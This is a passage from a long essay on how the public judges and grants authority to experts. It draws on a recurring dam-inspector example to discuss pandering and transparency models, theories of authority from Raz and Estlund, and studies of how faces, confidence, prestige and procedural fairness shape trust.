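An inspector can also change his verdicts to try to look competent. In 2001, Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled this temptation for an elected leader whose information suggests that a popular policy is wrong. They call it pandering when the leader chooses that policy anyway.

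An able supervisor can gain by pandering. Suppose a town thinks there is an 80% chance that its dam is sound. Half of all inspectors are able and always right, while the rest are right 60% of the time. The town assumes that inspectors report what they find. An able inspector finds that the dam is unsound.

If the inspector condemns the dam, the town will suspect a mistake. Able inspectors would condemn such a dam 20% of the time and weak ones 44% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4). The town's estimate of the chance that he is able therefore falls from 50% to 31% (0.2 ÷ 0.64). If he passes the dam, the estimate rises to 59% (0.8 ÷ 1.36).

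He has more reason to be honest if the truth may come out before his reappointment. If events prove him right, the town will put the chance that he is able at 62.5%, and if they prove him wrong, at zero. Suppose the truth has the same chance q of coming out whatever he decides. Honesty is then better for his reputation if:

0.625q + 0.3125(1 − q) > 0.588(1 − q)

This holds when q is above about 31%. But if he condemns the dam, it will stay empty and nothing will prove him right. He therefore does better by passing it unless the chance of exposure is above 47%. If only a once-in-a-century flood would expose him and his term lasts ten years, that chance is under 10%.

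A real inspector may care more about the people downstream than about his reputation. The town may also notice the temptation to give popular verdicts and give him less credit for them, which would weaken the temptation but might not remove it. Still, the example explains why supervisors may need stronger evidence for an unpopular verdict than for a popular one. A Stanford GSB (2011) article on this research calls this an asymmetric burden of proof.

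Leaders in the 2001 model do not always pander. Some improve their chances of re-election by making an unpopular choice that serves the public, and some even have a reason to make one that is both unpopular and harmful. Canes-Wrone and Shotts found that US presidents whose approval ratings were well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise's *Presidential responsiveness in election year politics*. This fits the theory if such presidents expect the same election result whatever they do, although popular and unpopular presidents may differ from others in other ways.

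### Showing decisions and showing results

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that watching the inspector more closely can make pandering worse if people see his decisions as well as their results.

A cracked dam can illustrate Prat's main example. The crack is equally likely to come from a shifting foundation or shrinking concrete, and each needs a different repair. Half of all inspectors are able, and their tests always identify a shifting foundation but are no better than a coin toss when the concrete is shrinking. The other half are weak, and their tests are uninformative in both cases. No inspector knows whether he is able or weak.

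Suppose first that the town sees only whether the repair worked. If it did, the town's estimate of the chance that the inspector is competent rises from 50% to 60%, and if it did not, the estimate falls to 33%. The inspector wants the repair to work, so he follows his tests, and it works five times out of eight.

Now suppose the town also sees which repair he ordered, and expects him to follow his tests. It would judge him as follows:

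| Repair ordered | Chance he is able if it works | Chance he is able if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 67% | 50% |
| Concrete | 50% | 0% |

If the foundation is shifting, ordering the foundation repair gives an inspector 67% instead of zero. If the concrete is shrinking, he gets 50% whichever repair he orders. He can therefore only gain by ordering the foundation repair, even when his tests point to the concrete. Once every inspector does this, repairs work only half the time, and the town learns nothing about which inspectors are able.

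Prat shows that this problem arises only when one finding is sufficiently better evidence of ability than the other. If able inspectors recognised both causes equally well, watching them choose repairs would do no harm. His model also leaves out bribery, which would give the town another reason to watch.

Investment funds may be a real case. When Prat was writing, US mutual funds had to publish their holdings every six months, and managers could make their portfolios look better just before the date. In an earlier version of his paper, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2004), Prat suggests that the theory may help explain why mutual funds tended to outperform pension funds. But the two kinds of fund differ in many ways, so this is weak support for the theory.

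Showing results can also do harm if people count every mistake equally. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that an expert who expects others to learn the results may choose whatever is most likely to prove correct, even when the opposite mistake would do far more harm. Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of being unsound, and will burst if it is. Emptying the reservoir costs £1 million and a burst costs £100 million. The inspector should order the owner to empty it, because passing the dam has an expected cost of £10 million. But if the town judges him by how often he is right, he will pass the dam, because it is 90% likely to be sound. To prevent this, the town would have to weigh his mistakes by what they cost.

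Letting supervisors deliberate in private does not always help. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* presents a model in which politicians sometimes misrepresent their evidence to one another in private, because each wants the group to adopt a policy popular with his own voters. The members of an inspection board might do the same if they all depend on the same farmers for reappointment.

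### Reasons the public cannot follow

In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objects to the demand that experts justify their decisions to the public. Experts often act on reasons that only people with similar training can appreciate. If they have to explain themselves to everyone else, they may invent a simpler justification for what they were going to do anyway. O'Neill similarly worries that people may massage the truth when they know their words will become public. Nguyen thinks the demand can have a worse effect, leading experts to stop acting on their best reasons and do only what they can justify in public.

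Suppose the dam inspector notices that the seepage has turned slightly cloudy. After thirty years on packed-earth dams, he suspects that water is carrying soil out from inside. All the gauge readings are within their published limits. If he has to justify every order to the town by citing a gauge, he can exaggerate a reading or let the matter drop. An inspector who wants to avoid trouble may eventually stop looking at the colour of the water.

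But secrecy also protects bad reasons. An inspector who can justify a decision by citing only his experience could be hiding a bribe or a grudge against the owner, or he could be sincere but wrong. Nguyen accepts that transparency helps to expose corruption and bias, and he regards the choice as a trade-off.

Under O'Neill's proposal, the inspector could reduce the conflict by giving his full reasons to other dam engineers, who would understand why cloudy water matters. However, Shapiro warns that professions policing themselves may punish marginal members while ignoring bad practices that most members share. Defenders of self-regulation reply that insiders know the risks better and can get information that outsiders can't. The reviewers should therefore understand the work but not depend on the people they review, which in a small field may mean bringing reviewers from abroad.

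### What to disclose

The town would gain most from learning how the inspector's verdicts turned out. But even an unsound dam can stand for decades, so Prat's advice to hide decisions and show results would work here only alongside random audits of both approvals and refusals. The auditors should publish how much harm each mistake could have done, so that an inspector does not lose his reputation for a cautious order that was sensible when he gave it.

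The town should also know who chooses and pays the inspector and his auditors. Residents can understand this without knowing any engineering, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that these arrangements can affect what auditors report. Publishing this information does not require the inspector to simplify his reasons or choose the repair that makes him look clever.

The case for publishing every decision as he makes it is weaker, especially if he is up for reappointment soon and the decision's results are years away. He could instead record his reasons and predictions in a sealed log that qualified reviewers and anyone investigating corruption could open at any time. He would log his note about the cloudy water the day he saw it, and the next team to drill into the dam could find out whether he was right.

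## Whether superior competence gives a right to command

Suppose audits convinced everyone in the dam town that a retired engineer who lives there judges dams better than the official inspector does. If she told the dam's owner to open the gates, he would be foolish to ignore her, but it isn't clear that he would have a duty to obey. He would have to comply if the inspector gave the same order, even though everyone agrees that the inspector knows less. So even when people can tell who is more competent, they still have to ask whether greater competence gives anyone a right to command them.

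*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) defines authority as the power to impose duties on other people at will. An inspector who orders an owner to open the floodgates has authority only if the order itself gives the owner a duty to open them, at least sometimes even when the inspector is mistaken. The owner might also open them to keep the town from flooding, which he ought to do anyway, or to avoid a fine, but neither reason requires the inspector to have authority.

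### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do, a view he calls the service conception. Someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on your own reasons by treating his orders as binding than by working out for yourself what those reasons require. Acting well in the matter must also be more important than deciding for yourself. For example, most people would let an inspector decide whether their street is safe, but would want to choose for themselves whom to marry.

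Raz holds that a legitimate order replaces the reasons behind it instead of adding to them. Suppose a household judges correctly 75% of the time whether it is safe to stay at home, and the inspector does so 90% of the time. If the household always follows his orders, it will be right 90% of the time. If it follows only the orders it agrees with, it will act as it would have without him, and be right 75% of the time.

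The household can benefit only if it knows whom to follow, so Raz requires that people be able to find out, through reasonable inquiry, that a supposed authority meets his conditions. Suppose the household has to choose between the inspector and a charlatan who is right half the time. Deferring will help only if it picks the inspector more than 62.5% of the time (0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75). A household that cannot tell the two men apart would do better to trust its own judgement.

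Viehoff makes the stronger demand that people usually be considerably better at recognising the authority than at judging the question themselves. In this example, they would need to be better at recognising the expert than at judging the question only if the charlatan were right less than 30% of the time, so Viehoff may be asking for too much. But he is right that a reliable expert is no use to people who cannot tell who the expert is.

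In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) doubts that people can know whether Raz's conditions for authority hold. She argues that his test gives them reason to act as if someone had authority, which is different from reason to believe that he has it. This distinction hardly matters to a household deciding whether to leave. Her worry about incommensurable values is more serious. A farmer may gladly let the inspector measure the seepage but want to decide for himself whether to give up the farm his grandparents built. If he has no common measure for comparing the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for himself, he cannot tell whether Raz's conditions hold.

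Other critics think Raz leaves something out even when his conditions plainly hold. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, discuss Stephen Darwall's alternative view that authority involves the standing to make demands and hold people to account. The retired engineer seems to lack this standing, since an owner who ignores her has made a mistake but hasn't disobeyed her. Rondel, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people, because part of the reason is the moral quality of the procedure rather than how good its results are.

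### "What makes you boss?"

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. He objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, which makes expertise a tempting alternative justification for its power.

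Estlund rejects this because he accepts what philosophers call an acceptability requirement, an idea he takes largely from John Rawls. Power over people must be justifiable on grounds that no reasonable person among them would reject. His objection then runs as follows:

1. Power over people is legitimate only if its justification contains nothing that some of them could reasonably reject.
2. The argument that someone should rule because he is wiser depends on the claim that he is wiser.
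3. For any proposed ruler, some people could reasonably reject that claim, even if it is true.
4. Therefore, his being wiser cannot justify his power.

The word "reasonably" excludes some objections. Someone cannot block a justification by claiming that his race should rule the others, or by complaining that the arrangement does not make him king. But a mistaken objection can still count. Estlund says that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that anyone could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In the dam town, a resident who distrusts the engineer because she is left-handed has no reasonable objection, but one who doubts that her experience with concrete dams applies to a packed-earth dam does, even if her experience does apply.

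Estlund therefore does not need the five-step argument that nobody who needs an expert could confirm someone's expertise. Suppose 900 of the town's 1,000 residents know from excellent evidence that the engineer is the wisest person there. If the other 100 have reasonable doubts, her wisdom cannot justify a law making all 1,000 obey her, though the 900 are still free to take her advice.

Estlund's argument depends heavily on its moral premise, which critics have attacked. Viehoff reports doubts about whether there is a principled line between reasonable and unreasonable points of view, and about whether the requirement is consistent. A reasonable person might reject the requirement, for example, and it would then seem to fail its own test. Estlund does not say exactly where the line falls, and in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003) he says he is assuming, not proving, that people can reasonably disagree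 about who has political wisdom.

Estlund tests the argument on John Stuart Mill's proposal to give everyone a vote and educated people more than one. Mill's plan is a moderate form of epistocracy, a system that distributes political power according to knowledge. It is hard to reject because, as Estlund grants, a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely, other things being equal. But it does not follow that a country will be better governed if its educated citizens have more votes.

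Suppose a country is voting on whether to flood a poor valley for a reservoir. Without education, people from rich families would vote correctly 50% of the time and people from poor families 65% of the time, because the poor know what it is like to lose a farm. Education makes anyone who gets it ten percentage points more accurate, but only the rich get it. The educated are then right 60% of the time and the uneducated 65%, so giving the educated extra votes would make the result worse, even though education improved the judgment of everyone who got it.

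Mill could reply that the extra votes should go to a sample of educated people that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund answers that the sample might still contain too many people with a harmful bias that nobody can measure, or one that nobody has thought of. He thinks people can reasonably reject the plan for this reason, given the history of arrangements that favoured some citizens over others.

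### The case for rule by the competent

In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan (2015) reports the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument that citizens have a right not to be ruled by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, and that democracy violates this right. A defendant could fairly complain if jurors who had ignored the evidence sent him to prison. Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint when ignorant voters choose the laws that bind them.

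This is a strong reply to anyone who treats equal votes as harmless. Each voter exercises a little power over everyone else, so if the engineer has to justify her power to the residents, a careless majority should arguably have to justify its power too. But Brennan's right implies only that incompetent people should not rule. It leaves open who should decide which people are incompetent, and Estlund expects reasonable people to disagree about that.

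Brennan has also suggested a milder arrangement, in which everyone votes and a body of knowledgeable people can veto laws but not make them. This limits the harm they could do, but they could still block a law that is badly needed. If a flood required a new law to lower the reservoir, for example, a veto could be as dangerous as a bad order.

In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey avoids the dispute over political wisdom by giving power to institutions whose expertise is not mainly political, such as those for public health or climate science. Each institution would issue binding orders within its own field, and its authority would come from its knowledge rather than from elected officials. One of her examples is the US government's response to Hurricane Katrina. Critics blamed an inexperienced presidential appointee at the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and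 accused state and city officials of delaying the emergency declaration FEMA was waiting for. Jeffrey imagines merging FEMA with the National Weather Service, so that a finding by forecasters would automatically trigger FEMA's powers.

She argues that such institutions could meet the acceptability requirement because, free from lobbyists and elections, they would interfere with people only for good reasons. She also thinks that non-experts mostly agree about who the scientific experts are, which is optimistic given how many people reject the scientists' consensus on climate change. Her example of an institution that already works this way is the World Trade Organization, which ruled on the European Union's ban on seal products. The example is doubtful because governments agreed by treaty to accept the organisation's rulings, so its authority comes at least partly from their consent.

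Jeffrey takes a different objection most seriously. If citizens ought to both believe and obey an institution, they may have no reasonable way to contest its decisions. She compares them to students whose laboratory director forbids an experiment for reasons they cannot understand. The students could show that the director was wrong only by running the experiment. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, people who relied on traditional healing and burial customs had no evidence they could use to challenge the medical experts. Officials dismissed their objections, and many of these people did not comply.

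Her remedy is for institutions to offer people options that suit different values. An evacuation order could let families choose between a public shelter and staying with relatives on higher ground. People must be able to take the options they are offered, and a choice between evacuation and a heavy fine would hardly include a poor religious minority. The remedy works best for orders about what each household should do. An order setting the reservoir's height cannot offer a choice, because the whole valley has to live with the same water level.

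In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel A. Bell defends political meritocracy. He thinks elections suit local government, but that a country's highest posts should go to officials who have passed examinations and then performed well in lower posts. He thinks China meets this ideal only in part. Such a system has an obvious advantage over an election between two people new to government, because a candidate for national office may already have spent ten years running a city and five running a province.

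The ladder lets people see some of this. They can learn that an official passed an examination and which posts he held, and the residents of his old city know whether the buses ran and the drains worked. But they usually cannot see why his superiors promoted him over others. He may have governed well, inherited a growing economy or had a powerful friend. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, 2012) found no evidence that the party rewarded strong economic growth with higher rank, but found that ties to top leaders did help. Even a perfectly fair ladder would mostly show how well an official achieves the goals his superiors set. It would not show whether doubling a city's factory output was worth the cleaner air its residents lost.

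Bell accepts that people outside the hierarchy may not see its power as legitimate, and suggests that a referendum could endorse the system. This would help, but the system's authority would then rest on a popular vote as well as on the officials' merit.

### Whether the objection defeats democracy too

In *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund's objection does not rule out every epistocratic arrangement, because Estlund does not consider all the plausible ones. Estlund's treatment of children suggests this is right. He is inclined to defend denying them the vote, and admits that people often support this by saying that children have worse judgement than adults. If nearly everyone can reasonably accept that comparison, they might also accept others, such as the one behind a rule that only qualified engineers may inspect dams.

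Lippert-Rasmussen nevertheless agrees, without appealing to reasonable disagreement, that greater expertise need not confer authority. His reason is that the choice of who decides can change which options are available. Suppose farmers will share their well readings with an elected board but not with an appointed expert. The board can use the readings to lower the reservoir gradually, while the expert can only empty it or leave it full. If the board's options are worth 80 and 70 points to the town and the expert's are worth 60 and 20, the town does better with the board even if the board picks its worse option and the expert his better one.

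Mulligan makes a more damaging criticism. He argues that Estlund's objection to epistocracy is unsound because it would also make every other plausible system illegitimate. He accepts for the sake of argument that Condorcet's theorem applies to elections, and calculates that the majority in any group of more than 2,633 independent voters who are each right 52% of the time is more likely to be right than an enlightened despot who is right 98% of the time. But if educated people might have hidden biases that outweigh the benefits of education, voters might also have biases that outweigh the benefits of numbers.

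Mulligan gives evidence for some of these biases. The economist Bryan Caplan found that the American public undervalues markets, trade with foreigners and labour-saving technology, and is too pessimistic about the economy. Other researchers found that racism cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. Caplan judges the public's opinions against those of economists, a standard some people could reasonably reject. However, Mulligan needs only to show that his doubts about voters are as reasonable as Estlund's doubts about the educated, and Estlund allowed objections that had no evidence behind them.

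Estlund replies that unequal votes need a justification that equal votes do not. Under majority rule, someone who loses one vote may win the next, but under Mill's plan some citizens are formally and permanently subject to others. Mulligan answers that the natural starting point is no government, not democracy, so democracy also needs justifying. He adds that citizens of democracies already obey officials they did not elect.

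Estlund's distinction still has some value, because only unequal votes rank people. But he also holds that democracy has authority partly because everyone can reasonably agree that it makes better decisions than chance would. Mulligan casts doubt on that claim, and pointing out that votes are equal does not defend it.

Mulligan would solve the problem with a stricter definition of a reasonable objection, one that excludes appeals to biases nobody has evidence for. I think this works only if the same standard applies to both sides.

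Critics of Mill's plan would then need evidence that educated people share a harmful bias, and its defenders would need evidence that the people they want to favour judge better. Objections to giving graduates extra votes would probably still hold, since graduates differ from other citizens in class and income, but an objection to requiring dam inspectors to know engineering probably would not.

### When people would choose different experts

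Viehoff reaches Estlund's conclusion without the acceptability requirement. He starts from the service conception, on which an expert's authority makes up for the weaknesses in other people's judgement. Authority can do this only if people can identify the expert reliably enough to benefit. To rule a whole society, one expert must also have authority over most of its members, so they must be able to identify the same person.

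People can often recognise practical skill, since those who disagree about much else can still agree that a roof leaks or that a car runs. But governments also decide what people ought to do when important values conflict, which takes moral judgement. People can check someone's moral record only by comparing it with their own considered opinions. A resident who thinks farms matter more than a small reduction in risk will identify one person as wise, and a neighbour who thinks the opposite will identify another. Each might be right to defer to the person they chose, but neither expert would have authority over the town.

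Traits that people can judge without relying on their moral views, such as a lack of bias, do little to identify experts, because too many candidates share them. People could also benefit from following an expert without knowing that she is one, as young children do when they obey their parents. Viehoff thinks this is too risky in politics. If people obeyed whoever held a certain title, ambitious but incompetent people would seek it, and subjects who did not know why the title had once indicated competence would not notice when it no longer did.

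This argument doesn't require a definition of a reasonable person, but it depends on how much people actually disagree. In a small community with shared values, everyone might identify the same wise elder, and Viehoff's objection to her authority would no longer apply. Estlund's might not apply either if nobody there had a reasonable doubt about her.

Viehoff also separates the claim that people must obey someone because he is an expert from the claim that experts should fill offices that already have authority. He rejects the first claim in politics, but he thinks there is some reason to prefer experts for office. Suppose the town needs one person to coordinate evacuations, and residents will follow whoever holds the post. They are safer if the better candidate gets it, even if they can't tell which candidate that is. Only the people making the appointment need to be able to tell. The town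 may still have reasons to choose its officials differently, such as the value of making decisions as equals.

### Which supervisors need consent

A supervisor who only reports what he finds needs to be reliable, but he doesn't need anyone's consent, because he claims no authority over them. A retired engineer can publish her opinion of a dam, for example, and people can ignore it. Someone whose verdict binds people needs more than competence. A surgeon also needs the patient's consent, and a referee needs the players to have agreed to the rules.

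Emergencies are a partial exception. Viehoff describes a doctor on a plane who tells another passenger how to revive someone having a heart attack. The passenger ought to do as the doctor says, even though she never agreed to obey him, because she already has a duty to help and following his instructions is the best way to do so. If she had no such duty, his medical knowledge would not create one.

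The dam inspector's orders bind people who never agreed to them. Estlund's account of juries suggests how this could be legitimate. A jury's verdict has moral force even when it is wrong, because it comes from a procedure that tends to reach the truth and that reasonable people can accept. A coin toss would be just as fair to the defendant, but people would have little reason to respect the result. Estlund adds that if it would be wrong for people to refuse consent to such a procedure, the procedure can have authority over them as if they had consented. The owner of a dam above a town could hardly justify refusing all inspection. The inspector's authority would then come from his office, and his competence would be part of the reason to obey it.

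That supports his authority to establish whether the dam is sound, but not to settle every question that depends on the answer. Suppose he estimates that the dam has a 2% chance of failing each year with a full reservoir and a 0.5% chance with a half-full one, and that keeping it half full would leave forty farms without enough water. The town needs him to estimate those risks reliably, but someone authorised by the farmers and the people by the river should decide whether the lower risk is worth the harm to the farms. If the inspector orders the reservoir kept half full, he makes that choice for them, and his record of predicting seepage does not show that he chose well.

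## The signs people actually use, and how well they track competence

Goldman and Anderson advise novices to check an expert's credentials, his interests and whether other experts agree with him. But a resident who meets the dam inspector at a public meeting will probably first notice things like his face, how sure he sounds, how the other engineers treat him and whether he lets her finish her question. Psychologists have measured how much these signs sway people, but they have less often tested whether the signs track competence.

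### Faces

Todorov and colleagues (2005), in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, showed people photographs of the winner and the runner-up in US congressional elections and asked which looked more competent. They discarded the answers of anyone who recognised either face. The candidate judged more competent won 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House races, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When 40 people saw each pair for only one second, their choices matched 67.6% of the Senate results.

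In one set of Senate races, combined ratings of competence, intelligence and leadership based on candidates' faces had a correlation of 0.58 with the margin of victory, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ratings of honesty or likeability did not predict the margin, so a generally pleasant face does not explain the result.

The finding has held up outside the United States. John Antonakis and Olaf Dalgas (2009) asked Swiss children to choose a captain for an imaginary boat trip from pairs of French parliamentary candidates, and the children picked the election winner about 71% of the time.

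These figures probably overstate the effect on votes. Matthew Atkinson, Ryan Enos and Seth Hill (2009) found that parties out of office tend to run more competent-looking challengers in seats they have a real chance of winning, so some of the link between faces and results comes from where parties run these candidates. After allowing for this, they estimated that a Senate challenger's face shifted the vote by about four percentage points among independents and less among party supporters. The effect did not change the winner in any of the 99 races they studied.

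Todorov and colleagues knew of no good evidence that people can read traits such as competence accurately from faces. They recall that Charles Darwin nearly missed his voyage on the *Beagle* because the captain thought a man with such a nose would lack energy. In a more systematic test, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri found that competent-looking chief executives earned more, but found no evidence that their firms performed better.

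### Confidence

People who know more about a question are often surer of their answers, so it can be reasonable to listen to a confident adviser. But the relation is often weak, and an adviser can sound surer than he is. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when an adviser's confidence does not match his accuracy.

The participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and could win money for accuracy. For each photograph, they made an estimate, received advice from an invented adviser, and could then revise their answer. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident on average, and was either always right or always wrong for the first five photographs.

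In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those photographs. Compared with hesitancy, confidence slightly raised the credibility of accurate advisers, from 3.67 to 4.00 out of 5, but lowered that of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23.

The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out if the adviser was right. Some found out for free, some could not find out, and others could find out by giving up a lottery ticket. The table shows how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's.

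| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% of the way | 63% of the way |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| Available for a price | 77% | 54% |

With free feedback, the difference in the first row was small enough to be due to chance, and people followed advisers based on their accuracy. Without feedback, they relied on confidence instead, and accurate advisers were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

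People without feedback gave confident, accurate advisers a credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 4.41 from people who could see that those advisers were right. But they followed the advice just as closely, as if the advisers' confidence proved them right.

Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When people had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, 53% of those with a hesitant adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. So people not only believe an overconfident adviser more, but are also less likely to find out that he is wrong.

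People might check more carefully when their lives depend on a dam than when they are guessing weights for a small prize. But the residents have no easy way to check most of the inspector's approvals, so their position is similar to that of the participants who received no feedback. An inspector who sincerely overrates his own judgement will also sound just as sure as a good one.

Feedback can make confidence informative again. Suppose an inspector says he is 95% sure of each of ten predictions about seepage, and the residents agree to stop believing him if he gets three or more wrong. If he is right 95% of the time, he has about a 1% chance of losing their trust. If he is right only 60% of the time, the chance is about 83%.

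### Prestige and professional standing

A newcomer who can't tell which hunter is best can watch whom the other hunters listen to. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White's *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001) argues that natural selection favoured people who did this. Learners gain by copying the skilled, and they offer respect and favours in return for being allowed to watch. Later learners can see this respect and use it to find a good model without comparing everyone's results themselves. The paper distinguishes prestige, which people give freely, from dominance, which rests on fear.

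Much of their evidence came from ethnography and earlier research, but experimenters have since tested parts of the theory. In an experiment by Maciej Chudek and colleagues (2012), three- and four-year-olds watched bystanders pay attention to one adult and ignore another for ten seconds. The children's odds of copying the first adult were more than twice their odds of copying the second.

Copying prestigious people makes sense if their first admirers had seen them get good results. Otherwise, later learners repeat an early mistake, as the scientists did in Huang's model. Henrich and Gil-White also expected learners to copy successful people broadly, because it is often unclear which of their habits led to success. A resident might therefore trust a famous bridge engineer about an earth dam.

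Experts might be expected to judge other experts better than bystanders would. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, who attended six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Everyone briefly described their training and experience, then rated how well they and the others would do on factual questions about their field. They answered five to ten questions privately, discussed their answers, and answered again.

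The participants agreed closely about who the best experts were, even when most of them had just met. Across all the workshops, people's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them. Experienced people generally received higher ratings, and in some groups people with more publications or better qualifications did too.

These ratings were a poor guide to who would answer accurately. Across the six groups, the correlation between how highly experts were rated and how accurately they answered ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the accurate experts was to test them.

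That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. The groups had only 13 to 25 members, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Highly rated members tended to be slightly more accurate, with an average correlation across the six groups, weighted by size, of about 0.18 both before and after discussion. Standing may therefore have been a slight guide to accuracy, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Five questions are also too few to measure anyone's accuracy well, so the correlations would understate any real relation.

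The study compared experts with one another, not with the public. Burgman and colleagues cite research showing that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. Professional standing could therefore help the town choose an engineer over a plumber but be nearly useless for choosing between two engineers. The town would do better to consult several engineers, because after discussion a group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as that of its most highly regarded member.

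### Fair treatment

Residents who appeal against an order to leave their homes learn little about how well the inspector understands dams, but they do learn whether he listened, treated the farmers and the river-dwellers alike, and explained himself. According to fairness heuristic theory, which the psychologist Allan Lind and others developed, people use such observations to make up for what they don't know.

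According to the theory, someone who accepts an authority's decisions may gain from belonging to a well-run group, but the authority may also exploit her. Because she usually can't find out directly whether it is trustworthy, she treats fair procedures, which she can see, as a sign that it will not abuse its power, and decides on that basis how far to cooperate.

If this is right, fairness should matter most when people know least about the authority. Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind tested this in 1998 by varying what people knew about an authority and whether it let them voice an opinion. *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects* (van Dijke and Verboon, 2010) reports that having a voice had the strongest effect in that study when people did not know whether the authority was trustworthy, and less effect when they already knew whether it was.

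Van Dijke and Verboon extended the idea to taxes. They prompted 60 psychology students to think about either high or low trust in authorities, then described a tax office that behaved fairly or unfairly. Fairness made the students more willing to comply only when they had been prompted to think about low trust, and a field study found a similar pattern. In an earlier experiment by David De Cremer and Tom Tyler, however, giving people a say increased cooperation more when trust was high. Both results could be right, because a person who expects an official to ignore her gets little from being allowed to speak but can still watch whether he applies the rules accurately and without bias.

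Two further findings complicate the theory. In *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects*, Van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer (2010) argue that unfair procedure damages trust mainly when the authority has a lot of power over people, as a dam inspector does. In three studies, Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos found that people with little prior trust reacted especially well when procedure and outcome were both good, while those with high prior trust reacted especially badly when both were poor, so each group responded most strongly to treatment it had not expected.

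Tyler's research on police and courts is the best-known evidence from outside the laboratory. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who felt that the police or courts had treated them fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and this mattered more than whether they got what they wanted. But a survey cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that people who already respect the police are more likely to call their treatment fair.

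In police experiments, a polite script has not reliably produced trust. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues had officers at 30 of 60 roadside breath-testing operations follow a script designed to be fair and respectful, and drivers who heard it thought better of the police. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland, where drivers trusted the officers less than the comparison group did. One possible reason is that drivers can tell when an officer is reciting.

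Courtroom studies involve people with more at stake. Grootelaar and van den Bos, in *How Litigants in Dutch Courtrooms Come to Trust Judges*, questioned 483 litigants at a Dutch district court. The fairer litigants thought their hearing was, the more they trusted judges, and the link was stronger among those who saw their outcome as unfavourable. A bad outcome may prompt people to look harder at how the judge reached the decision. But this is again a correlation, and a litigant who already trusts judges may see the same hearing as fairer.

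Hulst, van den Bos and colleagues (2017), in *On Why Procedural Justice Matters in Court Hearings*, ran two experiments with litigants, one at bankruptcy hearings and one at criminal hearings. Shortly before the hearing, some litigants answered three questions about times when they had acted without caring what others thought. Afterwards, their opinion of judges depended less on how fairly they felt treated than other litigants' opinions did. Hulst and colleagues take this as evidence that people in court normally pause to look for clues about how to make sense of an unfamiliar situation, and that fair treatment is one such clue. They randomised the questions but not the judge's behaviour, so the experiments help explain the link between fairness and trust but don't prove that fair treatment causes trust.

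Fair procedure is reasonable evidence of good will, because a judge who has taken a bribe or despises the defendant has less reason to hear him out. Fair procedure is much weaker evidence of competence. A judge can listen patiently, treat both sides alike and still misunderstand the forensic report. Similarly, the inspector could hold a fair hearing about seepage after misreading the seepage itself.

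Fairness and competence partly overlap. In *Speaking of justice*, Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2020) interviewed Dutch criminal defendants about what made a hearing fair. The defendants mentioned accuracy and the information behind decisions, as well as respect, neutrality and a chance to speak. An inspector who refuses to hear from a farmer who has watched the same wet patch for twenty years is being unfair and also ignoring evidence.

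An unfair hearing can therefore be stronger evidence about competence than a fair one. Suppose half of all inspectors are competent, and that 90% of competent inspectors and 80% of incompetent ones hold proper hearings. A proper hearing raises the chance that an inspector is competent from 50% to only 53%, while a refusal to hold one lowers it to 33%.

### Recognising better work

Residents could ignore the inspector's manner and compare his reports with those of other inspectors, but Plato's Socrates would say that they lack the knowledge to do so. Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested a similar claim in the third study of *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999).

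"Unskilled and Unaware of It" (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) gave 84 Cornell students a grammar test and asked them how they had done. Those in the bottom quarter scored better than about 10% of the group on average, but thought they had beaten about 61%. Several weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back and marked five tests by other students, which ranged from poor to excellent. The strong students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students' marks.

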